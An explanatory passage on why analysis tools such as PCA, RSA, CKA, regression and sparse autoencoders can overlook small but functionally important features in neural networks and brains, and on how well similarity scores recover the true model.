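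Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for interpretable features inside language models, also favour large signals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a long list of units, only a few of which are active for any one input. Training usually minimises squared error, as PCA does, and in many versions it also adds a penalty for active units. Leaving out a feature with variance 10 adds 10 to the average squared error, while leaving out one with variance 1 adds 1. If representing either feature adds a penalty of 2, the total is lowest when the autoencoder keeps the large feature and drops the small one, even if the language model's output depends equally on both.

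## What do the tools report about networks whose computations are known?

Nobody has a complete list of the features a brain region computes, so researchers who analyse a brain with these tools cannot check what the analysis has missed. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks to compute features chosen in advance, then analysing those networks.

### Two features learned equally well

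Their simplest network takes 32 binary inputs (64 according to an appendix) and has four hidden layers, the last with 64 units. One of its two outputs computes an easy feature, the value of a single input. The other computes a hard feature, the sum of four other inputs modulo 2 (1 if the sum is odd, 0 if it is even). The remaining inputs are random, and the network has to learn to ignore them.

The hard feature is difficult to learn because changing any one of the four inputs reverses the answer. Someone who knew only three of them would have to guess. No weighted sum of the inputs gives the right answer, so the network has to build intermediate features. The easy feature needs almost no learning. Even in a network with random weights, a linear decoder could read it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy.

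After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs. It computes each output from a weighted sum of the 64 units in the last hidden layer, so the two features have equivalent roles from that layer onwards. But Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%.

Part of this gap opened after the network had mastered the easy feature, because the variance that feature explained kept growing for a long time, especially while the network was getting better at the hard one. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. A neuroscientist recording from units of this second kind might well group them with units that carry information about only the easy feature.

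### Principal components and regression

When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the network's activity on its first two principal components, they saw two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible effect. They then kept only those two components and computed the network's outputs from them. Accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. When they removed the leading components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

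With more easy features, the hard feature separated along a later principal component, the third in a network with one easy feature and the sixth in a network with four. A network that classifies photographs may compute hundreds of features, so a hard one could lie far beyond any component that a researcher would plot. The team also tried t-SNE, a non-linear plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together. It showed the hard feature clearly when there was one easy feature, but with four the hard feature would have been difficult to spot without labels.

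The variance figures also determine the results of regression. A model with only the easy feature would explain over half of the network's variance, and a model with only the hard feature would explain about 5%, even though each model has one of the two features the network computes.

### Similarity between networks

The problem first appeared in RSA. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to report both an easy and a hard feature. They compared these with networks trained on labels that matched the easy feature perfectly, and with networks for which only the hard feature was useful. The networks that reported both features had RDMs very similar to those of the easy-feature networks. Correlation distance, Euclidean distance and CKA all gave much the same pattern.

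The CKA formula predicts such a result. Consider a network that represents just two independent features, one with ten times the variance of the other, as in the 2025 figures. Its CKA score is 0.995 with a network that has only the large feature and 0.10 with one that has only the small feature.

Networks that compute the same hard features can also look unlike one another. The 2024 experiments used many pairs of features, with five networks trained on each pair. Two networks that computed the same pair of sums modulo 2 were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features. Changing the distance measure or using rank correlation gave similar results.

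This complicates the use of other individuals to set noise ceilings. Suppose a researcher set the ceiling at how well one hard-task network predicts another. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network trained only on easy tasks could match the second network better than the first does, and so exceed the ceiling, without being able to do the hard tasks.

Similarity scores between image networks also depended on the task. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour. The average RSA score was 0.62 between two networks trained on shape but 0.41 between two trained on texture, which is a harder task. Two untrained networks scored 0.62. If the score measured shared computation, these results would imply that the texture networks had less in common than the untrained ones.

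### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

The simplest explanation is that the network learns the easy feature first and builds the rest of its activity around it. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone and added the easy one only after the networks had learned the hard one. The hard feature then started with more variance, but the easy feature overtook it soon after the networks began to learn the easy one. The final gap in variance was smaller than in networks trained on both features from the start, so learning order contributes to the effect but does not fully explain it.

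A second cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each network in the table has two hidden units. In the first network, one unit computes AND (both inputs are 1) and the other computes OR (at least one is). In the second, each unit responds to one of the two input combinations for which XOR is 1.

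| Inputs | XOR | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both networks compute XOR exactly. The first subtracts AND from OR, and the second adds its two units. But in the first network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) evoke the same pattern, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) evoke the two patterns that are furthest apart. In the second network, these two pairs are swapped. With squared Euclidean distances, the correlation between the networks' RDMs is −1, the lowest possible score.

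The example also shows that a feature can explain little of the variance in a network that computes only that feature. If the four inputs are equally common, each network's total variance is 0.375, and XOR explains 0.125 of it, or one third. The rest comes from differences between inputs that have the same XOR value, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the first network. These differences are a by-product of how the network computes XOR, but a regression on the XOR value alone cannot explain them.

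A real network has many more units and probably mixes such solutions, which spreads the variance over more directions. To count all of this variance, the 2024 paper replaced the hard feature's value in the regression with a label for each of the 16 possible patterns of its four inputs. Any function of those inputs is a weighted sum of the 16 labels, so the regression can capture every intermediate step that depends only on those inputs. Combining this regression with the change in training order gave four comparisons.

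| Training | Hard feature's value only | All patterns of its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature explains far more | A large gap remains |
| Hard feature first | Smaller gap, easy feature still ahead | No gap, or hard feature slightly ahead |

The two causes together therefore account for the gap in these networks. However, the regression on all patterns may overestimate the variance due to the hard feature. Before training, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature, even though the network could not yet compute the hard feature. Some of the variance they explain after training may also be unrelated to computing the sum.

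How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, networks learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other in only 10%. The networks' outputs were correct for all four, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. The paper suggests that networks learn common features earlier because more of the training examples contain them. Part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated, though. A feature present in a fraction p of the examples has variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. Even if the network separated "present" from "absent" equally well for both, the rare feature would produce only 36% as much variance.

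In transformers, the amount of variance a feature explained also depended on its position in the output. The researchers trained these networks to read a string of letters and report eight of its features one after another, in an order that varied between networks. Features reported earlier generally explained more variance just before the output, but order had little effect in the part of the network that reads the string. With English sentences, features with many possible answers, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance near the output than features with only two, such as whether the noun was plural.

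Why networks learn simple features first is still an open question. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression of the training data. On this account, a network adopts a more complex feature only when it has enough data for the improvement in prediction to outweigh the added complexity of the model. The theory covers features that compete to predict the same label, whereas each feature in the 2024 experiments had its own output.

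*Position* (2026), a paper on how networks change during training, suggests that networks may simply favour patterns that occur often, and that simple patterns happen to be common in natural data. The 2024 experiments do not rule this out, because although the easy and hard features were equally common, each of the 16 input patterns behind the hard feature appeared in only about one example in 16.

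### Changing one answer at a time

The gap in variance would matter less if the network didn't use the small signal. Systems do carry signals that they may not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but that only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

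For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues used regression to estimate a trained network's average activity pattern when the feature was present and when it was absent, and subtracted one from the other. They then added a positive or negative multiple of this difference to the network's activity for every test input. Using the easy feature's difference, they could reverse the network's answer about the easy feature for every input without changing any answer about the hard one. Using the hard feature's difference, they could likewise reverse the answers about the hard feature without changing those about the easy one, unless the change in activity was extremely large.

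The signal that explained only about 5% of the variance controlled one of the network's two outputs. Reversing the hard answers also took a smaller change. If one balanced feature has ten times the variance of another, its "present" and "absent" patterns are √10, or about 3.2, times as far apart.

The test shows that these signals are enough to change the answers, but a strong intervention can override other signals that normally contribute. This would be a bigger concern in an earlier layer or in a brain than in the last hidden layer of such a simple network, where each output depends on a single weighted sum.

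### When the effect weakens or reverses

The easiest feature to learn does not always explain the most variance. In the 2024 paper, researchers also trained image networks to name an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance in the layer that pools activity across the image. But in ResNets, which have shortcut connections that carry activity past some layers, shape explained the most. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and asked only yes-or-no questions, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in the ResNets.

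The result can also depend on the layer. In transformers that read strings of nested brackets, the depth of nesting explained the most variance in the reading stage. Just before the output, the type of the first bracket, which is much simpler to compute, explained the most.

The training method also affects which feature dominates. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Simple networks trained with moderate dropout and Adam, a variant of gradient descent, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. The easy feature still dominated earlier in training, even when accuracy on the hard one had reached 90–95%. Transformers trained on letter strings favoured simple features with or without dropout.

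A researcher therefore can't correct for the effect just by giving harder features more weight. The experiments that removed the gap in the simple networks required retraining them and knowing exactly which inputs each feature used, and neither is possible with a brain.

Nobody has directly tested whether brains also represent simple features more strongly than equally important complex ones. Brains probably learn by different rules from these networks, and the energy that neural activity uses may affect how strongly brains represent each feature. Movement signals unrelated to the task can dominate recordings from mouse cortex, but this does not show that they dominate because they are simple.

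### Larger networks

The tasks in these experiments were artificial and the networks small. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) studied a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers extracted 10,000 features from the network's last hidden layer and rated a feature as more complex if a linear decoder could recover it only late in the network. Grass and sky were among the simple features, and whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

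Complex features tended to emerge later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and time of emergence. By the end of training, they tended to contribute less to the network's decisions. But when the researchers removed the most complex features, the network's performance fell noticeably. They concluded that many complex features matter little individually but a lot together.

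This agrees with the small networks on learning order, but it is weaker evidence about size and importance. Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by multiplying its value by its effect on the score for the chosen category, then averaging the magnitude of the result over images, so a larger or more common feature counts as more important by definition. The removal experiment is more informative because it directly measures the effect on the network's performance.

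*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found a more extreme mismatch in a language model. The first two principal components of its final internal state carried 90% of the variance but contributed almost nothing to predicting the next word or word fragment. The model's ability to predict it was spread over about 400 directions with much less variance.

The paper studied six language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To keep prediction performance within 5% of normal, the researchers had to retain 70–90% of the dimensions of the internal state, regardless of how the variance was distributed. They attribute the location of the variance to the models' architecture, so this is not another case of simple features crowding out complex ones. Still, as in the small networks, the leading components can omit most of what a working language model uses to produce its output.

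### Are these really biases?

One objection is that the differences in variance reflect real differences between the features, so "bias" is the wrong word. Computing a sum modulo 2 takes intermediate steps that copying an input does not. The sizes of the signals also have effects, since reversing the answer about the easy feature takes a larger change in activity. Signal size can influence later learning too. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activity, with labels that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both were highly predictive.

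The 2024 paper counts the features as having equal roles because each determines one output once the network has computed it, but concedes that a feature's role could include the work of computing it. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues sympathise with the objection, but reply that they are concerned with bias in the conclusions researchers draw. Whatever one calls the difference in variance, someone who looked only at the first two components would conclude that the network computes one feature, when it computes two.

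The objection is right about what the variance measures. The regression on all input patterns showed that the hard feature's inputs account for more activity than its final value does, so the 5% figure understates how much of the network's activity goes into computing that feature. But the researchers could run that regression only because they already knew which four inputs to look at. Researchers studying a brain usually hope to discover the relevant features from the recordings, and the largest signals are the easiest to find.

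## Can two systems compute the same thing and look different?

The two XOR networks described above give the same outputs but have opposite RDMs. Only one of them computes AND and OR as intermediate steps. RDMs can also differ between systems whose neurons do the same job but prefer different stimuli.

### Four neurons on a ring

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four neurons that respond to a direction between 0° and 360°. Their preferred directions are 90° apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The only free parameter is φ, the angle by which the whole set is rotated from 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For φ between 0° and 90°, the responses are as follows.

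| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | cos φ | 0 | 0 | sin φ |
| 90° | sin φ | cos φ | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | sin φ | cos φ | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | sin φ | cos φ |

A later stage can recover the direction perfectly whatever φ is, although the weights it needs depend on φ. It represents each neuron by an arrow that points in the neuron's preferred direction and has a length equal to the neuron's response, then adds the arrows. For the 0° stimulus, neuron 1 contributes an arrow of length cos φ at angle φ, and neuron 4 contributes one of length sin φ at angle φ − 90°. Their horizontal parts add up to cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, and their vertical parts cancel, so the result is an arrow of length 1 at 0°.

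The similarity between the patterns does change with φ. The patterns for neighbouring stimuli, such as 0° and 90°, have an inner product of sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0° and 0.5 when φ is 45°. The patterns for opposite stimuli always have an inner product of 0. When φ is 0°, all the squared distances are therefore 2, and the four patterns form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. When φ is 45°, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites, so the patterns form the corners of a square. Linear CKA between these two systems is √(2/3), or about 0.82.

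Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a turn preserves the inner products among all stimuli only if a single rotation or reflection of activity space carries every stimulus's old pattern to its new one. The ring fails this condition because no rotation or reflection can flatten a tetrahedron. The inner products change because the neurons' responses are cut off at zero. If responses could be negative, the inner product for any two directions would be twice the cosine of the angle between them, whatever the value of φ.

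Adding neurons makes the effect smaller. For n equally spaced neurons with the same broad tuning, where n is a multiple of four, the similarity of neighbours varies by (2/n) tan(π/n), as a fraction of a pattern's similarity to itself. The variation is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But it stays large if each neuron's tuning narrows as the number of neurons grows.

Training can also leave a large network with few distinct neurons. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input from the activity of a hidden layer. In one network with 15 hidden neurons, noisy training updates pulled the neurons' preferred directions together until only four distinct directions remained. In other networks, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. As training continued in the first network, the four directions kept turning, and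 the similarities between its responses to different stimuli changed too.

The researchers then trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character and estimated each network's φ from its neurons' responses. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between two images 25° apart correlated with the absolute value of φ (0.76), but the error in reproducing the images did not depend on φ (0.03). CKA between two networks fell steadily as the difference in φ grew (a correlation of −0.91). In three standard vision networks, including a ResNet, CKA scores for responses to rotated images also depended on the starting angle, but the researchers do not claim that the function stayed the same in that case.

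The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all directions alike. Suppose a later stage had to tell the horizontal stimuli (0° and 180°) from the vertical ones (90° and 270°). When φ is 0°, it can add the responses of neurons 1 and 3. When φ is 45°, the patterns for the two horizontal stimuli have the same sum as those for the two vertical ones, so every weighted sum of neurons has the same average for both groups and cannot separate them. The RDMs therefore reflect a real difference in what a weighted sum can distinguish, but that difference is irrelevant to a system that only needs to know the direction. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth likewise say that the dependence on φ is not always a flaw, since a researcher may want to distinguish such codes.

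### How much freedom a function leaves

The ring allows one kind of change, but a network with more spare capacity allows many more. The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, in which the hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to Qh without changing the output.

A hidden layer can also carry signals that don't affect the output. Suppose the stimuli vary independently in colour and shape, each with variance 1, and the network's task is to output the colour. Let the first hidden unit equal the colour and the second equal k times the shape, and let the output copy the first unit. The output is correct for every k, but shape accounts for none of the hidden layer's variance when k is 0 and 90% of it when k is 3.

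Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived formulas for all the weights that minimise such a network's training error. They distinguish four types of solution, and the general type includes the other three.

| Solution type | What it minimises besides training error | What can change in the hidden activity |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost anything |
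| Least-squares | The overall input–output map, W₂W₁ | Almost anything |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity and output weights | Rotation and reflection only |
| Minimum weight-norm | The weights of both layers | Rotation and reflection only |

Each quantity is a sum of squares. The general and least-squares types differ in how they handle inputs that never varied in training. For instance, if every training stimulus had the same size, changing the size might change a general solution's answer about colour, but not a least-squares solution's. Neither type restricts k in the example, but both minimum-norm types require k to be 0, because a response to shape adds to the sum of squares without reducing the error.

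Each of the two minimum-norm types therefore has a single RDM for a given task, but the two RDMs can differ. Suppose the network has to output both colour and shape, and colour has 16 times the variance of shape in the input. The minimum weight-norm solution keeps this 16 to 1 ratio in its hidden layer, while the minimum representation-norm solution reduces it to 4 to 1. The two types are the same if all the input directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

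Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom the other types have, using a task in which a network learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy of categories, such as plants and animals. They found a general solution whose hidden patterns, plotted as points, traced the shape of an elephant. It solved the task perfectly, but the similarities between its patterns reflected none of the hierarchy.

### What this does to RSA and regression

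In the colour example, CKA between the networks with k = 0 and k = 3 is only 0.11, although they compute the same function. The regression score again depends on the direction, and is perfect from k = 3 to k = 0 but only 10% from k = 0 to k = 3. Conversely, two networks with k = 1 could use different hidden units for the output, so that one gives colour as its output and the other gives shape. Their hidden layers would still look identical with every tool.

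Braun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated networks that moved randomly among the solutions of one type. A least-squares network's RSA correlation with other networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The correlation between networks of the minimum-norm types stayed constant, but it was below 1 when the two networks were of different types, even if they computed the same function.

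Linear predictivity scores depended mainly on the types of solution the two networks used. On average, they were only slightly higher for networks that computed the same function than for networks that computed different functions. The lowest scores came from using a minimum-norm network to predict a least-squares one, as in the 10% case.

The same freedom may help explain why activity patterns in animals can change over days or weeks while behaviour stays stable, which researchers have seen in several species and brain regions. In the simulations, a decoder fitted to a network's initial hidden activity soon stopped working, though the network's output had not changed. Brain activity could drift similarly if later stages adjusted their weights to match.

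### Why trained networks may use less of this freedom

These results describe which solutions exist but don't show which ones learning finds. Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would favour the minimum-norm types. Requiring good performance on new data was not enough to favour them, because least-squares solutions with arbitrary hidden activity can generalise just as well. Requiring resistance to input noise was not enough either, because that noise affects the output only through the overall map W₂W₁, which is the same for every least-squares solution.

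Noise in the weights has a different effect. In the colour example, suppose each output weight varies randomly with variance σ². The extra squared error is σ² times the sum of the hidden units' variances, so it is σ² when k is 0 and 10σ² when k is 3. It is larger when k is 3 because the irrelevant shape signal leaks into the output whenever its weight is not exactly zero. Braun and colleagues proved that, when both layers have noisy weights and the noise in each layer is scaled in a particular way, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error. Brains have unreliable synapses, so they might be under a similar pressure, but the proof covers only two-layer linear networks.

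Braun and colleagues also tested networks with non-linear hidden units that classify handwritten digits. They altered the responses of a trained network with 1,024 hidden units to 1,024 images until the table of activity looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class. They also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding hidden units that have no connection to the output, or multiplying a unit's incoming weights by some number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes made the similarities between images uninformative about the task and made the network more vulnerable to noise in its weights, as the linear theory would suggest.

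### Recurrent networks with shared dynamics

The elephants were built deliberately, so they don't show how much networks differ after ordinary training. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* provides evidence on this from 2,880 trained networks for each of three tasks. In a recurrent network, the activity at each moment depends on the current input and on the activity a moment earlier. The networks came in four architectures and three sizes, and their units used either tanh or ReLU as the activation function, which converts a unit's summed input into its response.

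In one task, networks had to remember the last non-zero value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. The researchers compared the networks' activity using SVCCA, and the scores grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function. CKA produced similar groupings. All the networks had learned the task well, so the scores reflected differences that had little effect on performance.

The researchers then looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay constant, or nearly constant, while the input is constant. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values. It also had unstable ones, which steer the activity towards the right memory when an input arrives. For each network, the researchers started the activity near each fixed point many times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The tables of these transitions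 were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

A second task, generating a sine wave of a requested frequency, gave much the same result. In each network, the activity circled a single fixed point at close to the requested frequency. The third task was to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. The networks stored the running total as a position along a line of approximate fixed points. The arrangement of these points still differed between the two activation functions, but not much between architectures. The simplest architecture added up the input along one direction of activity, while the others used several.

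Some of this agreement follows from the tasks. A network that holds any of eight memories indefinitely needs at least eight stable states, whatever its design. The task less obviously determines the routes between those states, so their similarity is better evidence of a common solution. The researchers found the fixed points using each network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. The comparison also requires networks with the same number of fixed points, and in the memory task the researchers discarded the few that had a different number.

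The most serious result for similarity scores came when the researchers gave untrained networks the inputs from the third task. By SVCCA, trained and untrained ReLU networks were more similar to each other on average than either was to tanh networks. A researcher who relied on SVCCA might therefore conclude that an untrained ReLU network is a better model of a trained ReLU network than a tanh network trained on the same task is.

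### Computing on encrypted activity

In all these examples, a linear decoder can still read the answer from the activity. Lampinen and colleagues point out that computation does not require this in principle, and give the example of homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it first.

In a toy version, you choose a secret odd number, such as 101. To encrypt a bit (0 or 1), you add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. For example, 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and 0 might become 0 + 4 + 505 = 509. To decrypt a number, you divide it by 101 and look at the remainder, which is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0. For 714 the remainder is 7, so the bit is 1.

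Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11 and decrypts to 1, the sum of the two bits modulo 2. Multiplying them gives 363,426, which leaves a remainder of 28 and decrypts to 0, the AND of the two bits. Sums modulo 2 and ANDs are enough to build any logical function, provided the random parts do not grow past 101. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and limit this growth.

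A system that worked like this could compute the same function as an ordinary network. But its activity for the same stimulus would change completely each time it drew new random numbers, and the distances between patterns would mostly reflect those numbers. PCA, RSA and regression would reveal nothing useful without the secret number.

Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar practical constraints may push brains and artificial networks towards simpler codes that resemble one another. They don't suggest that brains encrypt their activity. A brain with noisy neurons could also hardly rely on the toy scheme, because adding just 1 to 714 changes the decrypted bit. These are good reasons to expect readable codes, but a readable code can still mislead. In the networks with easy and hard features, both features were linearly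 readable, yet an analysis could easily miss the hard one.

### What similarity scores say about decoding

Similarity scores have a functional meaning if the information a system uses is linearly readable. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive this meaning by imagining many decoding tasks, each of which assigns a target number to every stimulus. For each system, they find the weighted sum of units that best matches the targets, subject to a penalty on large weights. They then multiply the two systems' outputs for each stimulus and add up the products. The total is large if the outputs agree.

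Harvey and colleagues average this total over random tasks whose targets have equal variance and are uncorrelated between stimuli. When the average is scaled so that every system gets a perfect score when compared with itself, it is exactly linear CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the output instead of the weights, the average is the CCA score. The penalty on weights makes CKA more sensitive to large signals, and it has the same effect in ridge regression.

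In the ring example, once we subtract the mean, any task on the four stimuli is a mixture of three: reporting the horizontal coordinate, reporting the vertical coordinate, and telling the horizontal stimuli from the vertical ones. When φ is 0°, the decoders produce equally strong outputs for all three. When φ is 45°, they produce the same outputs for the two coordinates but nothing for the third task. CKA is therefore (1 + 1 + 0) / √(3 × 2), or 0.82, which is below 1 only because of the third task, and a system that reports direction never has to perform that task.

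The same is true of the two networks that report colour. Their best decoders for colour give identical outputs, and the score of 0.11 is due entirely to shape, which neither network reports. A low CKA score means that linear decoders would, on average, extract different things from the two systems, but the systems can still match on the tasks they actually perform.

A high score is more informative, but it is also an average. Harvey and colleagues show that one can calculate the lowest agreement on any single task from the same tables of activity, and it may be far below the average. Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. Harvey and colleagues also prove that if this distance is small and the activity has been normalised to suit the decoder, the decoders' outputs must be close on average. The reverse holds only when the difference between the systems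 is confined to a few dimensions. Otherwise, many small differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance but have little effect on the average decoder.

These theorems apply to linear decoders and a finite set of stimuli. The assumption of uncorrelated targets also gives equal weight to tasks that few animals would need, such as giving unrelated answers to two nearly identical photographs. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a researcher with a particular hypothesis could compare decoders for one chosen task instead of averaging over all tasks. For the two networks that report colour, choosing colour would raise the agreement from 0.11 to 1, but the researcher would have to know in advance to test colour.

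## Does the best score pick out the right model?

When researchers rank networks by their similarity to a brain, they assume the network that works most like the brain will score highest. They can test this assumption on simulated data, because they know which model generated it.

### How model recovery works

Researchers call this test *model recovery*. It has five steps.

1. Choose a set of candidate models, and pick one of them to generate the data.
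2. Simulate an experiment with this model in place of the brain, ideally with as much noise as a real experiment has.
3. Fit every candidate to the simulated data from scratch, including the one that generated them, and score each on held-out data.
4. Note whether the generating model gets the highest score.
5. Repeat with many simulated datasets, and with each candidate in turn as the generating model.

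Recovery accuracy is the share of simulations in which the generating model wins. With 20 candidates, guessing would give 5%.

For example, suppose the two candidate models are the four-stimulus system from the explanation of RSA and the version with unit 1's response tripled. If the original generates the data without noise, ordinary RSA gives it a score of 1 and the tripled version 0.59, so RSA identifies the right model. Regression without a penalty makes identical predictions from both, so its scores can't distinguish them.

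High recovery accuracy does not prove that a ranking will work on a real brain, because no candidate is a perfect model of a brain. But if a method often fails to identify the true model when it is among the candidates, we have little reason to trust the method when the true model is missing.

### Networks in place of a brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tried to identify six image networks from their activity. Three were convolutional (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), CORnet-S had recurrent connections, ViT-B/32 was a transformer, and MLP-Mixer combined image patches through fully connected layers. They sampled 3,000 units from each layer and used 3,200 images of objects from Brain-Score. The activity had no noise. The correct candidate had the same architecture as the target network but different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer,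 whose candidate and target were identical.

CKA gave the correct architecture the highest score for every network, though some of the others came close. Ridge regression, tested on held-out images, identified the correct architecture for most layers, but a wrong one had a higher median score for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S sometimes predicted a ResNet18 better than another ResNet18 did, which would have led a researcher to infer recurrent connections in a network that has none.

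Regression had also done worse than CKA when Kornblith and colleagues used both to match layers. Avitan and Golan (2025) point out in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that this earlier test did not use held-out data, so overfitting could explain the result. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the errors that Han and colleagues found.

Even a correct architecture did not always get a high regression score. AlexNet predicted macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. The comparison is rough because recording sites and network units differ in number and noise, but it suggests that AlexNet would have scored little or no higher if the brain had been another AlexNet.

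Neuroscientists do not expect any candidate to match the brain in every detail, so they more often ask broader questions, such as whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues therefore left the true architecture out of the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as models of three other networks. The table shows the number of layers for which the two families' average scores did not differ significantly.

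| Network to identify | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

CKA had been better than regression at finding the exact architecture, but it failed to separate the families in 15 layers, while regression failed in 10. Scores also varied widely within each family, so a researcher who tested only one or two networks from each could easily choose the wrong family.

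The choice of images also affected how far the correct network stood out. Han and colleagues measured this by taking the difference between its score and the average score of the others, then dividing by the sum of the two. If the correct network scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the result is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. Photographs and images of objects gave higher values than textures and noise, even in early layers, although Brain-Score used textures and noise to evaluate models of the early areas V1 and V2. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, which may explain part of the difference.

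### Recovery from simulated human judgements

Noise in real data makes recovery harder. Realistic noise is difficult to simulate for brain recordings, so Avitan and Golan simulated behaviour instead. They started from the THINGS dataset, in which people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. The dataset covers 1,854 objects, and they used about 4.5 million of its judgements.

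To predict these judgements, they multiplied the activity in a network's last layer by a matrix of fitted weights, W. The similarity S between two photographs is the inner product of their transformed patterns. The odd one out should be the photograph that is not in the most similar pair, so the probability of choosing a from a, b and c is

p(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

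The temperature, T, sets how variable the choices are. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the most likely choice has a probability of 67% when T is 1 and 51% when T is 2. In the human data, one person's choice matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan set each network's temperature so that its simulated choices were as variable as the human ones.

They did this for 20 vision networks with a range of architectures and training methods. Each fitted network then generated choices for new sets of three photographs. The researchers scored how well each of the 20 networks, starting again from its original activity, predicted those choices on photographs not used for fitting. They ran 30 random samples for each generating network, making 600 simulations for each dataset size.

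The generating network had the best score less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training judgements, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million.

The errors were systematic. One network, a ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions (CLIP), often scored highest on data generated by other networks. Four networks ranked below second place, on average, on data they had generated themselves.

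Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 principal components. This gave all the networks the same number of weights to fit, which removed any advantage that those with more units might have had from their extra weights. Adding ten more networks lowered the maximum recovery rate to about 70%. In this larger set, the best-scoring network had the same type of training objective as the generating network only a little over 70% of the time, and the same was true of the type of architecture.

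We cannot apply these figures to brain recordings. A judgement is a single choice among three options, while a recording gives many continuous measurements for each stimulus, with noise that neurons or voxels may share. Avitan and Golan say their results cannot show how serious the problem is for neural data. The exact percentages also depend on which networks are in the set.

### Why the wrong network won

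Avitan and Golan looked for properties that predicted how far the generating network would beat, or lose to, each rival. One such property was how much fitting a network to human judgements had changed its RDM. Networks whose RDMs had changed a lot were harder to recover from their own data and were weaker rivals on other networks' data. The RDM of the CLIP ResNet-50, which won so often, had changed the least.

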